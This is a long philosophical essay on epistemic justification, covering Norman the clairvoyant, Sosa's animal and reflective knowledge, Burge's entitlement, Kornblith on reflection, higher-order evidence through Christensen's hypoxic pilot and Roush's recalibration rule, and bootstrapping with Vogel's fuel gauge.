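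Internalists have attacked both premises. According to Gage, Crisp argues that the further beliefs do not really grow more complex, in which case people may be able to form any one of them. In *Bergmann's dilemma*, Rogers and Matheson (2011) describe what they think are versions of strong internalism that avoid the regress and versions of weak internalism that avoid the objection about accidents. *Bergmann's Dilemma and Internalism's Escape* (2012) appeals to direct acquaintance as a source of assurance from the believer's own point of view.

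Gage defends Michael Huemer's *phenomenal conservatism*, which holds that if something seems to a person to be so, she has at least some justification for believing it, unless she has a defeater. A seeming is an experience that presents something as true. It is not a belief about a source, so it appears not to start a regress, and it makes the resulting belief feel different from a stray hunch. Bergmann replies by asking whether the person must also conceive of the seeming as relevant to her belief. If she must, and must be justified in doing so, the regress returns. If she must but needs no justification, a mistaken or even irrational conception of the seeming would meet the requirement, and Bergmann does not see how that could help.

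Gage thinks that Huemer's principle survives this. Even if it does, it does not support the demand for a view of the source. Under it, if it seems to a toddler that there is a ball behind the sofa, that seeming alone gives her some justification for believing it, whatever she thinks of her eyes. Norman would also have some justification if his clairvoyance presented the President's whereabouts to him as vividly as sight presents a ball.

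### What might be wrong with Norman's belief

People who reject the demand can still feel that Norman should not believe what he does, and they need to explain that feeling. Bergmann (2005), in *Defeaters and Higher-Level Requirements*, offers an error theory, which explains why a false claim looks true. On his account, people often cannot avoid having a defeater unless they have a favourable view of the source of their belief, so it is easy to mistake a view that people often need for one that justification always requires.

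*Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) defends the view that reliability explains justification by applying a similar idea to Norman. It rejects several earlier replies and proposes that a kind of higher-order defeat undermines Norman's belief. This is plausible if Norman is an ordinary adult, who would know that people usually find out where the President is from the news or by seeing him. He ought to be suspicious of a firm conviction about it that comes from nowhere, just as he would be if he suddenly felt sure of a stranger's middle name. BonJour stipulates that Norman has no evidence against his having the power, but it is hard to imagine an ordinary adult who has none, so readers may be reacting to a defeater that they have supplied themselves.

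We can test this by imagining a child from a species whose members are all clairvoyant from birth. She believes that her mother is on the far side of the hill, but she has never considered how she knows such things. She has no more of a view of her source than Norman has, yet it is much less clear that she is unreasonable. If she is reasonable, the problem with Norman's belief is that he has reason to distrust it, and his case does not show that every believer needs a reason to trust their beliefs.

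### Children and animals

Opponents also say that the demand over-intellectualises justification by requiring thoughts that many believers cannot have.

1. Young children and some animals have justified perceptual beliefs.
2. They lack the concepts of belief and reliability.
3. A creature without these concepts cannot have a view of how reliable the sources of its beliefs are.
4. So some justified beliefs are not backed by a view of their source, and the demand is false.

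Alston uses a version of this argument several times. His dog knows that it is about to go for a walk because it sees him getting out its chain. The dog has no concept of one proposition supporting another, so it cannot believe that the chain is good evidence of a walk. Alston also points out that people apply ideas such as obligation and reproach only to creatures that can govern their conduct by norms. If justification consists in meeting one's obligations, as BonJour supposes, it does not apply to infants and dogs, even though they learn about their surroundings by perception.

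Sellars rejects premise 1. In his view, even an accurate "This is green" from a small child is only superficially like an adult's report. BonJour's account commits him to rejecting the premise too, at least for the sort of justification he has in mind. Alston answers that if philosophers reserve "knowledge" for critically reflective people, they will need another word for what everyone else gets by looking and remembering. Sellars could accept the new word and still disagree with Alston. Both could agree that the dog is usually right about walks and cannot defend its opinion, but disagree about which of these facts determines whether it knows.

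The objection therefore won't persuade someone who shares Sellars's starting point. Externalists hold that justification does not require awareness of what justifies a belief. According to the abstract of Bergmann's *Justification without awareness*, they treat children's ordinary beliefs in obvious facts as paradigm cases of justified belief. They therefore judge theories by whether they fit premise 1. They can at least ask what positive reason there is to give it up. The main reasons offered are BonJour's argument from responsibility and the case of Norman, and both face difficulties. Hofmann, in *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, goes further and defends the possibility of *rational* subjects who respond to reasons without being able to reflect on them.

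Someone might instead deny premise 2 and credit young children with some grasp of seeing and being mistaken. Experiments bear on when this grasp develops, but the argument requires only one creature that has justified beliefs and lacks the concepts, and a one-year-old or a dog might be one. Premise 3 is easier for a defender of the demand to resist. She could require only *evidence* that a source is good, and claim that a creature may have and respond to such evidence without thinking about the source. The toddler's feeling of ease when she sees something clearly might count. But this much weaker demand is for something close to confidence monitoring, which is quite different from the knowledge that Sellars required.

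Kornblith (2019), in *Our Rational Nature*, extends the point about children to adults. In an example from Gilbert Harman, a man believes there is a candle in front of him. There is one, but a mirror hides it and shows him the reflection of another candle off to the side. Harman supposed that the man infers his belief, without noticing, from how things look and from a belief that appearances normally match reality. Kornblith objects that very young children and animals make the same mistake with mirrors, although they have no concepts of appearance and reality. They must form their beliefs by some simpler process, and adults presumably have that process too. An adult may sincerely say that he relied on the normal connection between appearance and reality, but his belief in that connection probably did nothing to produce his belief about the candle.

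### Sosa and Burge

Some philosophers accept that small children can have justified beliefs but still give a special status to people who can assess their own beliefs. The best-known proposal is Ernest Sosa's distinction between *animal knowledge* and *reflective knowledge*. A person has animal knowledge when her belief is true because of her competence, as when a toddler's good eyesight leads her to a true belief about a ball. She needs no view of that competence. To have reflective knowledge, she must also believe, competently, that her belief came about in this way. An optician watching the toddler can have both kinds of knowledge about the ball.

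Sosa's distinction doesn't restart the regress, because the optician's belief about her own eyesight needs only to be competent. It can be animal knowledge, which doesn't need a further belief to support it. The distinction also explains why people have mixed feelings about Norman. If his clairvoyance is a real competence, he may have animal knowledge of where the President is but lack reflective knowledge of it. This will not satisfy BonJour, who thinks Norman isn't justified at all.

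In *Perceptual Entitlement* (2003), Tyler Burge distinguishes two kinds of epistemic right, or *warrant*. One is justification in a narrow sense, which depends on reasons that the believer has. The other, *entitlement*, needs no such reasons, and the believer doesn't have to understand what her right rests on or even be able to find out. Burge holds that perceptual beliefs have entitlement when they come in the right way from a perceptual capacity that is working properly and is reliable in its normal environment, where it acquired its connection with the things it represents. On this view, someone fooled by an illusionist is still entitled to believe what she sees, because what matters is how reliable her vision is in its normal environment.

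Burge can therefore accept the argument from children and animals if "warranted" replaces "justified". Like Sosa, he also thinks reflective adults have something that children and animals lack. In a passage Kornblith quotes, he says that a being without the concept of itself, expressed by "I", would not have "a fully realized rational agency" even if it were sensitive to the norms of reason. On his view, such a being can be entitled to beliefs based on perception, but it cannot take full responsibility for what it believes.

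### Is reflection special?

Kornblith doubts that reflection gives beliefs any special standing. The usual reason for wanting people to reflect is that unreflective ways of forming beliefs can go wrong. But reflection, he argues at length in his earlier book *On Reflection* (2012), is another process in the same mind and can go wrong too. If the mere possibility of error means that a belief needs checking, then the check needs checking as well, and so on without end. If it does not, an unreflective belief may have been acceptable without a check.

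In *Our Rational Nature* he adds evidence that reflection often misleads people about themselves. In one experiment he cites, people judging the quality of goods on a table clearly preferred the object furthest to the right. In others, the typeface of a scientific abstract influenced people's opinion of it, and the smell of a room influenced their moral judgements. Other researchers have struggled to reproduce some effects of this sort, so the evidence is probably weaker than he suggests. His main point is that people in these situations believe they can tell by introspection how they reached their judgements, and mention only sensible considerations when explaining them.

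Kornblith concludes that people unconsciously infer which processes produced their beliefs, though they seem to themselves to be observing them. The inferred account tends to be flattering however the belief arose, so it is no evidence that the belief was rational. He accepts that people are often rational but thinks reflection is a poor way to find out when they are.

In his reply to Kornblith (2016), Paul Boghossian says that a thinker is responsible only for mental steps that she has in some substantial sense *performed*. She performs the steps of her own reasoning, but she does not perform the steps by which her visual system turns light into a view of a room, so nobody can blame her for those. This would give deliberation a special status even if it were no more accurate than sight. Kornblith's evidence is still a problem for anyone who identifies the steps of reasoning with the reasons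 that people consciously rehearse. If a shopper chose the right-hand object because of its position and then thought of its fine weave, considering the weave did not lead her to choose it.

A stronger reply to Kornblith is that people can improve their beliefs by reflection without knowing how they formed them. Suppose that a woman has read a hundred gauges and got ninety right. On reflection, she notices that some readings do not fit with the others, and she withdraws six of the ten wrong ones and five of the right ones. Of the readings she keeps, eighty-five are right and four are wrong, so about 96% are right. Her reflection was fallible, but it helped, and she did not need to reflect on the reflection itself. If she had only invented good reasons for every reading, she would have stayed at 90% and perhaps become more confident. Whether reflection corrects beliefs or only rationalizes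 them is a question of fact, and the answer may vary by subject and person.

Kornblith could accept all of this. He would then treat reflection like any other second check, such as cleaning the glass on the gauge or asking a colleague to read it. Such a check is worth having when it catches more errors than it introduces. Reflection would then be useful but not necessary for justification, and the readings that were right from the start could have been justified before she thought them over.

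## What changes once a reasoner can ask whether its faculties are reliable?

Kornblith regards reflection as another fallible mental process, like sight and memory. If he is right, an adult's beliefs about what she sees may be no better justified than a toddler's. But the adult can ask whether her eyesight is reliable, and she may conclude that it isn't. This may mean that a mature reasoner must take some view of her own reliability, even if simpler reasoners can manage without one.

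### Burge's critical reasoner

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge thinks human minds differ from those of other animals partly because people are capable of *critical reasoning*, which is reasoning while aware of one's reasons as reasons. A dog that sees its owner hang the leash back up may stop expecting a walk. A woman who believes the ferry leaves at six can likewise change her mind if she sees it leave at five. But she can also notice that her only reason is a timetable she read last summer, decide that this is a poor reason, and drop the belief without learning anything new about the ferry.

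The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes how Burge uses this capacity to explain why people are entitled to their ordinary judgments about what they are thinking. A critical reasoner makes judgments about her thoughts and whether they are good reasons. It would be absurd for her to try this if she didn't know what the thoughts were. Burge holds that she is entitled by default to judgments about her own thoughts.

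The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement also raises a problem for this account. Burge relies partly on judgments that make themselves true. For example, someone who judges that she is thinking about a ferry is thereby thinking about one. But she can make this judgment without knowing which of her thoughts are serving as her reasons, and she can still make simple logical mistakes. Critical reasoning requires more substantial self-knowledge, which people often lack if the experiments Kornblith cites are sound.

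Burge's argument describes the capacity that lets a reasoner form an opinion about her eyesight or memory, but it doesn't show that she needs one, because it is about her right to judgments about her own thoughts. If she can ask whether an old timetable is a good reason for a belief, she can also ask whether her memory of the timetable is. On Burge's account this capacity also makes her responsible for her beliefs, so we can criticise her, but not the dog, for ignoring a doubt she understands.

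### Believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment

One way to defend the claim that a mature reasoner must have a view of her own reliability is to consider each answer she could give when she asks whether her faculties are reliable.

1. Once a reasoner has asked whether one of her faculties is reliable, she can believe that it is, disbelieve it, or suspend judgment.
2. If she disbelieves it, she cannot reasonably hold beliefs that rest on that faculty alone.
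3. If she suspends judgment, she cannot reasonably hold such beliefs either.
4. So if she is to go on holding them reasonably, she must believe that the faculty is reliable.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. Suppose the woman decides that her memory for timetables is unreliable, but still believes, purely from memory, that the ferry leaves at six. She would have to say, "The ferry leaves at six, but my belief that it does comes from an unreliable source." This is consistent, since unreliable memories are sometimes right, and a friend could say the same about her without any oddity. But she is relying on her memory for the ferry time while judging it unreliable on such matters. That judgment is an undermining defeater, and if she has no other evidence, nothing is left to support her belief. If the harbour master also told her that the ferry leaves at six, there would be no conflict, because her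 belief would no longer rest on memory alone.

The clash is also limited to what the woman believes. She may go down to the harbour before six because she has nothing better to rely on, without believing that the ferry will be there. Fricker's reasoner, who doubts her senses, can likewise rely on them as the fugitive relied on the rickety bridge.

Stronger kinds of self-doubt lead to inconsistency. Sherrilyn Roush's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains an argument for this by Roy Sorensen. He calls someone an *anti-expert* about a proposition if either she believes it and it is false, or she doesn't believe it and it is true. Suppose a woman believes that the ferry leaves at six and knows that she believes this. Those two beliefs imply that she is not an anti-expert about the ferry, so she can't consistently think that she is. If instead she doesn't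 believe that it leaves at six, and knows that she doesn't, then thinking herself an anti-expert would commit her to its leaving at six, which she doesn't believe. So a consistent person who knows her own beliefs can't think that she is an anti-expert.

Andy Egan and Adam Elga extend this result to degrees of confidence, and Roush shows that even modest doubts lead to inconsistency. Suppose the woman is more than 99% confident that the ferry leaves at six and knows that she is. She also thinks there is more than a 5% chance that she is this confident and wrong. She is wrong only if the ferry doesn't leave at six, so she must think there is more than a 5% chance that it doesn't. Her confidence that it does must then be below 95%, which contradicts her 99%.

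This makes it hard to see how self-doubt could lead someone to revise a belief. Admitting that she may well be wrong makes her confidences incoherent, but without admitting it she seems to have no reason to revise. Egan and Elga suggest that she should conclude that she *has been* an anti-expert and change her belief for that reason. Roush objects that a fault she attributes only to her past self gives her no reason to change what she believes now.

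Premise 3 is less plausible than premise 2. Suppose the woman has thought about her memory for timetables and can't decide whether it is right 95% of the time or no better than tossing a coin between two times. If she finds these equally likely, she should expect it to be right 72.5% of the time, the average of 95% and 50%. She could then be 72.5% confident about the ferry without contradicting her view of her memory, but not 95% confident. Suspending judgment about a source therefore lowers the confidence she can reasonably have in information from it, but doesn't eliminate that confidence. Whether 72.5% is enough for belief depends on how one defines belief, and perhaps on what she would lose by missing the ferry.

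She may also say that she has no idea how reliable her memory is and refuse to put a number on it. Then there is no average to calculate, but it would still be odd for her to be nearly certain about the ferry on the basis of that memory.

### Three ways out

The woman might avoid all this by never asking the question. This works for a toddler, who can't ask, and for an adult who has never had occasion to, but it is less satisfactory as a policy. Roush's entry describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She can't keep her original confidence by deciding not to think about sleep, because she already understands what the remark suggests about her judgment. But people needn't take every such remark seriously. A person may ignore a known practical joker who says with a smirk that he has put a hallucinogenic drug in her coffee.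 She can also wonder about her memory, find no particular reason for concern, and keep trusting it, because a question without evidence behind it doesn't defeat her beliefs.

A reasoner can also avoid the problem by having views about particular faculties but none about its faculties as a whole. People mostly do this already. Someone may think he is good with faces, bad with names and fair at mental arithmetic, and never combine these views into an opinion about his mind in general. The argument by cases still applies to each faculty when he asks about it, but it no longer requires him to believe that his faculties are reliable in general, and he can provisionally use some faculties to examine others. Socrates, for example, doubted that he knew what virtue was but not that he could find out, and he took it for granted that virtue was good for the soul.

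Descartes gave up this advantage when he tried to doubt whole faculties at once. Roush observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that raising a doubt and settling it both seem to require some features of rationality that one does not doubt. The woman needed arithmetic to work out the 72.5%. If she suspended judgment about arithmetic and everything else, she couldn't work out what to do next.

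It is hard to explain, however, why local doubts should make people give up beliefs when global doubts should not. One possible rule is that people should give up a belief if, setting aside the faculty in doubt, they have no good reason to think that it is working. The doctor can set aside her diagnostic judgment and ask what a colleague would expect of someone who had been awake so long. But if a sceptic asks her to set aside all her faculties, she has no good reason left for anything, and under the rule she must give up every belief. Schoenfield, in *Deferring to Doubt*, suggests that no well-motivated principle recommends giving up belief in the ordinary cases without also recommending global scepticism. The natural reply is that the doctor has evidence that something is wrong, whereas the sceptic only points out that nobody has independent evidence that our faculties are reliable. This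 difference is real and is enough for practical purposes, but someone who thinks that a belief needs independent backing as soon as anyone questions it will not accept that it matters.

The remaining option is to hold something weaker than a belief. The woman might treat the reliability of her memory as a default assumption, which seems stable as long as she will drop it when she finds evidence against it. Foley's account of rational belief similarly requires that a person's beliefs would survive her own criticism if she reflected on them. He is optimistic that people who reflect will usually endorse their ways of forming beliefs. Fricker thinks he doesn't worry enough that they will come to doubt them instead. A person who does can't reply that she was only making an assumption.

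She might also have a degree of confidence in her memory without any outright belief about its reliability. The conclusion of the argument by cases is therefore too strong, because she can still reasonably hold beliefs from memory in this case. But her degree of confidence in her memory affects how sure she can be about the ferry.

### The pilot who may lack oxygen

Philosophers usually discuss these questions in terms of *higher-order evidence*, evidence about what evidence someone has or what that evidence supports. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) contrast it with first-order evidence, which is about the world. An X-ray is first-order evidence about a patient's lung, and the doctor's lack of sleep is higher-order evidence about her reading of the X-ray.

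The standard example is David Christensen's pilot. She works out in flight that she has more than enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the one she had planned on. She then sees from the altimeter that she is at 10,500 feet and remembers that flying above 10,000 feet brings a risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs judgment and that people rarely notice in themselves when it begins. Suppose her calculation was correct. We can ask whether she is still justified in believing that she has enough fuel, and whether she is still justified in believing that her figures show it. Each question can be answered yes or no, so there are four possible verdicts.

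| Justified in believing that she has enough fuel? | Justified in believing that her figures show it? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | If she always answered like this, she would never give ground to a warning about her own judgment |
| Yes | No | She could believe that she has enough fuel while believing that her evidence doesn't support this |
| No | No | She loses a justified belief even if she is perfectly well |
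| No | Yes | If she may believe that her figures show it, it is hard to see why she may not believe it |

Richard Feldman rejects the second of these verdicts. He argues that the belief "I have enough fuel, but my evidence doesn't support that" cannot be both true and reasonable. If it is true, the believer's evidence doesn't support the claim about fuel, so believing that claim isn't reasonable. Holding such a belief is called *epistemic akrasia*, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. Shatz's *Skepticism, Revisionary Metaphysics, and Why Epistemic Akrasia May Be Good for You* (2021) defines the akratic believer roughly this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* uses a wider definition, which also covers a pilot who remains highly confident while judging that this confidence is probably irrational.

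The altimeter reading is an unusual undermining defeater because it casts doubt only on the pilot's own reasoning. A colleague on the ground who made the same calculation from the same readings would have no reason to doubt the result. By contrast, if someone learns that a red lamp is shining on a cloth, the cloth's looking red is no longer good evidence of its colour for anyone who sees it there. The pilot has also learned only that she may be unable to tell whether her figures support her conclusion, which doesn't show that they fail to support it.

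### Roush's recalibration rule

Roush has proposed a rule for how much someone in this position should change her mind. It uses a *calibration curve*, which gives the objective probability that a person is right for each degree of confidence she might have. Psychologists find that very confident people tend to be overconfident and that people with low confidence tend to be underconfident. In *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, Roush (2017) writes the rule as follows, where P is the person's own confidence and PR is objective probability.

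P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

Suppose a person has confidence x in a claim, and the objective probability that the claim is true, given that she has confidence x in it, is y. Then her confidence should be y.

Suppose a birdwatcher hears a song from a hedge and is 0.95 confident that it is a chiffchaff. His sister has kept a record of his identifications and checked them against recordings. Of the 200 songs he identified with about this much confidence, he got 120 right, or 60%. If that is a good guide to the present case, his confidence that the bird is a chiffchaff should fall to 0.60. He should not multiply the two numbers, which would give 0.57, because he needs his original confidence only to find the relevant part of the record. The record might also show that he gets 70% right when he is 0.60 confident, and then he should become *more* confident of those identifications.

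Roush bases the rule on David Lewis's widely accepted *Principal Principle*, on which people's confidence should match what they take to be the objective chances. Someone who knows that a bent coin has a 60% chance of landing heads should be 60% confident that it will. The birdwatcher knows that he is 0.95 confident, and that when he is 0.95 confident the objective probability of a chiffchaff is 0.60. It seems to follow that the objective probability is now 0.60, and so, by the principle, that he should be 0.60 confident. Roush acknowledges that the step to the current objective probability isn't strictly valid as it stands. She avoids the gap by using a variant of the principle, on which a person who knows some fact should match her confidence to the objective probability given that fact. Here the fact is that the birdwatcher is 0.95 confident.

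This also solves the earlier puzzle about how self-doubt could give someone a reason to revise. The person compares her confidence with an objective probability, and coherence alone does not require the two to match. Unless she is completely certain about both her confidence and her reliability, she can coherently be sure of something and also think she is probably too sure of it, which gives her a reason to revise.

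A record is only evidence about the objective probability, and three correct identifications out of five are much weaker evidence than 120 out of 200. Learning from records also raises a technical problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* reports a result by A. P. Dawid that someone who makes a series of forecasts cannot coherently revise them on the basis of a finite record, however strongly it suggests that he is miscalibrated. Roush avoids this consequence by representing judgments about the record in terms of higher-order probability.

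The pilot has no record of her calculations at 10,500 feet, and she doesn't know whether she is hypoxic or which way her mistakes would tend. Roush deals with this by averaging. Suppose, for illustration, that half the people at this height become hypoxic. The pilot was 99% confident that she had enough fuel, and she is now 50% confident that her calculation was reliable. If it was unreliable, she has no idea how likely it is that she has enough fuel, so Roush uses the midpoint of the possible probabilities, 50%.

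0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745

Her confidence should therefore fall from 99% to 74.5%. If she were 70% sure that her calculation was unreliable, it would fall to about 65%. If she had initially been only 70% confident, it would fall to 60% with the original 50% doubt. Roush thinks 74.5% might be low enough to justify keeping to her planned course, depending on what is at stake.

The result depends heavily on using 0.5 for the case in which the pilot was unreliable. If she knew that people short of oxygen tend to overestimate their fuel, 0.3 might be more sensible, and her confidence would fall to 64.5%. To apply the rule, she needs some view of how she might be going wrong, and in practice that view may be little more than a guess.

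Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz raise a different worry, that rules of this kind give good reasoning too little weight. Suppose Anton and Ana study the same evidence. Anton reasons correctly and reaches the conclusion it supports, while Ana reasons badly and reaches the opposite one. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. If each adopts that success rate, Anton becomes 60% confident in his conclusion and Ana becomes 60% confident in hers, and they are equally rational by these rules. On Sliwa and Horowitz's alternative rule, both should be 60% confident in the conclusion that the evidence supports.

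Roush replies that Ana cannot follow this rule, because she has misread the evidence and cannot tell which conclusion it supports. Roush's own rule starts from whatever verdict the person has reached, so Ana can use it. But it seems to treat Anton and Ana alike if their calibration curves are the same. Roush's rule is therefore a good guide to how someone should respond to doubts about herself, but it leaves out something that matters when we evaluate her reasoning.

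### Keeping the belief despite the doubt

Some philosophers think that Anton and the pilot may keep their original beliefs. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that if such evidence can defeat a belief, a theory of justification must have two tiers, which leads to a puzzle. Roughly, one set of rules covers what the pilot should conclude from her fuel readings, and another covers what she should do when she has reason to think that she has misapplied the first. If her calculation was correct, the first set requires her to believe that she has enough fuel and the second forbids it. One could add a rule about which set prevails, but she might then get misleading evidence that she has misapplied that rule too. According to Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, Lasonen-Aarnio sees no satisfactory way for a two-tiered theory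 to avoid such dilemmas, and so doubts that misleading higher-order evidence can defeat a fully rational belief.

Others reach a similar conclusion with different arguments. Brian Weatherson and Allen Coates argue that a norm of rationality still applies to someone who has evidence that she hasn't followed it. A taxpayer who has filled in her form correctly still owes the amount on it, even if an accountant wrongly tells her she made a mistake. Ralph Wedgwood holds that if the evidence supports a conclusion, that is enough to justify believing it, whatever the believer thinks about the support. Timothy Williamson argues that a claim can be highly probable on someone's evidence even when it is also highly probable, on the same evidence, that the claim is not highly probable.

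Horowitz replies that if the pilot remains confident that she has enough fuel while believing that her evidence doesn't support this, she can only explain how she arrived at what she takes to be the truth by saying she got lucky. She might even have to be grateful for her hypoxia, since with a clear head she would have followed her evidence to what she takes to be a false conclusion. She would also accept some very odd bets, and she could use her confidence about the fuel as a reason to think that the altimeter had given her a false alarm. If she did this on enough flights, she could build up a long record of supposed false alarms and conclude that altitude doesn't affect her, without ever checking her oxygen.

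These consequences are hard to accept and count heavily against the second verdict in the pilot's case, but they leave the argument from conflicting rules unanswered. Other philosophers have addressed that argument directly. Conee argues in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that one of Lasonen-Aarnio's supporting arguments depends on an unjustifiable assumption. González de Prado denies in *Dispossessing Defeat* that a pilot who becomes cautious because of a false alarm is failing to respond properly to her reasons. On this view, her reasons were good, but because of the doubt she no longer possesses them.

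The two sides may also be answering different questions. Lasonen-Aarnio's side has a good case about what the fuel readings support, since the colleague on the ground has no better readings than the pilot and should believe there is enough fuel. But the pilot's correct calculation is of little help to her in deciding what to believe now. She would feel just as sure if she had made a mistake. She could act on the fact that she calculated correctly only if she could recognise it, and she has reason to doubt that she can.

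Horowitz's reply may not cover every case. Leon, in *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?*, reports that she considers such divided positions almost always irrational, which leaves room for exceptions. Sliwa and Horowitz discuss someone who thinks her evidence probably supports less confidence than she has but doesn't know how much less. It isn't obvious that she should adopt any particular lower level of confidence. Shatz complains that critics of akrasia have concentrated on mundane examples and neglected scepticism. A student who can't find a flaw in an argument that her senses are untrustworthy, but still believes she has hands, seems much less foolish than a pilot who ignores the altimeter.

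### The requirement that remains

The argument by cases supports a conditional requirement, not the broader claim that every mature reasoner must believe her faculties are reliable. If a reasoner has a view of how reliable a source is on some matter, and her belief about that matter rests on the source, she should be no more confident in the belief than that view and her other evidence together support. Her view may be a belief, a default assumption or a degree of confidence, and it may concern a single faculty in a single situation. If she understands evidence that the source is unreliable, she must take it into account, and declining to form a view does not excuse her from doing so.

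The pilot can meet this requirement either by becoming less sure about the fuel or by using an oximeter and finding that her blood oxygen is normal. The requirement doesn't specify which she should do, or what could entitle her to a favourable view of her own reliability. Lasonen-Aarnio would not accept it, because she would say that correct reasoning can sometimes entitle the pilot to her belief anyway. The requirement is also much better supported for doubts based on specific evidence than for the sceptic's doubt about every faculty at once.

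The toddler doesn't violate it, because she has no view about whether her eyes are reliable and doesn't understand evidence about them. The adult who has never asked whether his eyes are reliable doesn't violate it either, until someone gives him a reason to ask. When his optician tells him that he can't read number plates at the legal distance, he can no longer be as sure as he was of the plates he reads across the street.

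## Can a reasoner earn a favourable view of its faculties by using them?

The pilot at 10,500 feet could recover her confidence by checking her blood oxygen with an oximeter. But she would have to read the display with her eyes and interpret the number, perhaps with the same judgment she had begun to doubt. If a mature reasoner needs a favourable view of a faculty before she can be confident of the beliefs it gives her, and she can't get that view by using the faculty, something else has to warrant that view.

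### What a track record can justify

The track-record argument for the senses is epistemically circular, because whoever counts up the true beliefs has to use her senses to do it. Alston thinks the argument can still justify its conclusion.

Alston denies that the counter must be justified in trusting her senses before she can be justified in any entry in her tally. The circularity seems to spoil the argument because she apparently needs that prior justification, and the argument could then give her only what she already had. But suppose people are justified in believing what they seem to see, as long as they have no strong reason against it. The counter can then be justified in each entry without already having a justified view of her senses, and adding up the entries gives her a justification for such a view.

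Before the count, she took the reliability of her senses for granted in practice, and afterwards she believes explicitly, and for a reason, that they are reliable. Alston thinks the argument could even reassure someone in Descartes's position, who still relies on his senses but sees no good reason to. It could not persuade someone who had really stopped relying on his senses, because he would reject the entries.

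Alston also thinks there is a kind of assurance nobody can have. Suppose the counter asks whether she was justified in making each entry, such as the one saying that there was a tree in front of her at noon. To show that she was, she has to cite a principle, such as that people are justified in believing what they seem to see. Alston holds that this principle is correct only if sight is reliable, so she needs the reliability of her senses as a premise, and that is what she set out to support. Her argument is now logically circular and therefore worthless. Alston compares this to tying things down with rope. People can tie down any particular belief, but they can't also tie down the rope that holds it, the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

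Alston later raised a more damaging problem. A fortune-teller could count her crystal ball's successes by consulting the ball. If the ball were reliable, this track record would justify trust in it, just as a track record compiled using the senses justifies trust in them. So this kind of argument doesn't help anyone find out which sources deserve trust.

### Roxanne and the fuel gauge

The American philosopher Jonathan Vogel turned this problem into an argument against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Titelbaum retells Vogel's example in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne learns how much fuel is in her car by reading the gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it reliable or unreliable. She reasons as follows.

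1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right on this occasion.

She repeats this on many other days, with other readings, and concludes that the gauge is reliable. She gets 1 by eyesight and 2 from the gauge, both of which are reliable, and reasoning from a large sample is reliable too. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she has learned that her gauge works. Vogel calls this procedure *bootstrapping* and thinks nobody could learn anything about a gauge this way.

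Some arithmetic shows what is wrong with it. Suppose the gauge is either 90% accurate or 50% accurate, and Roxanne starts out thinking that these are equally likely. Because she takes the gauge's reading as the truth about the tank, she is certain to record a success every day, whichever accuracy it has. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, her confidence that the gauge is 90% accurate after one success should be

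(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

This is where she began, and she would still be there after recording a thousand successes. If the gauge is 50% accurate, about five hundred of those entries are false, but they look just like the others. Titelbaum's apt term for this, from his subtitle, is "no-lose epistemology".

Roxanne could keep a more careful tally. Given her initial doubts, she should be only 70% confident that the gauge is right on any given day, since 70% is the average of 90% and 50%. If she entered 0.7 of a success each day, she would have 70 successes after a hundred days, which only repeats the figure she put in.

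Stewart Cohen argues that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride 2017) discusses his example, in which Cohen is about to buy a red table for his son, who worries that it may be a white table under red lights. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. The boy would be right to be dissatisfied, because a white table under red lights would look red too. Yet if Cohen can know that the table is red from how it looks, his conclusion seems to follow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks knowledge comes too easily on any theory that lets a source provide knowledge to someone who doesn't know that the source is reliable. Alston's theory is one of these.

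The obvious remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, would leave them knowing nothing. To find out whether a source is reliable, they have to know whether some of what it told them was true. They could learn this from another source, but they would first have to know that the other source was reliable, and they would soon run out of sources. Ancient sceptics used an argument of this kind, known as the problem of the criterion.

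Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Cohen and James Van Cleve point out that Roxanne could bootstrap her way to animal knowledge that the gauge is reliable, and that this would help turn the rest of her animal knowledge into reflective knowledge. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) observes that using a method to certify itself seems deeply wrong, but that if the method is legitimate, it is hard to see why one may not use it that way.

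### Checks that can fail

A check is much more informative if it could have gone the other way. Suppose a carpenter judges by eye whether a board is smooth or rough, then runs his hand over it. He thinks it equally likely that his eye is right 90% of the time or only 50%. He knows his touch is right 90% of the time, and assumes the two senses err independently.

If his eye is 90% accurate, it will agree with his hand 82% of the time, because both will be right on 81% of the boards and both wrong on 1%. If his eye is 50% accurate, they will agree half the time. Suppose they agree on eight boards out of ten. This is nearly seven times as likely if his eye is 90% accurate as if it is 50% accurate, so his confidence that his eye is good should rise from 50% to about 87%. If they had agreed on only five boards, his confidence should have fallen to about 7%.

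This calculation uses a view about touch that the carpenter may not have earned. Suppose instead that he is as unsure of his touch as of his eye, so that four possibilities are equally likely: both senses are good, only his eye is, only his touch is, or neither is. Eight agreements out of ten should still raise his confidence in his eye to about 80%. If either sense were no better than a coin toss, the two would agree only about half the time, so frequent agreement suggests that both are good. He can therefore learn something about both senses without first having a favourable view of either.

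But he does have to assume some things. If both senses were *wrong* 90% of the time, they would also agree on 82% of the boards. They would agree on every board if he were having a consistent dream. The carpenter has ruled out these possibilities by leaving them off his list. He also relies on his memory and arithmetic to get from the boards to his conclusion.

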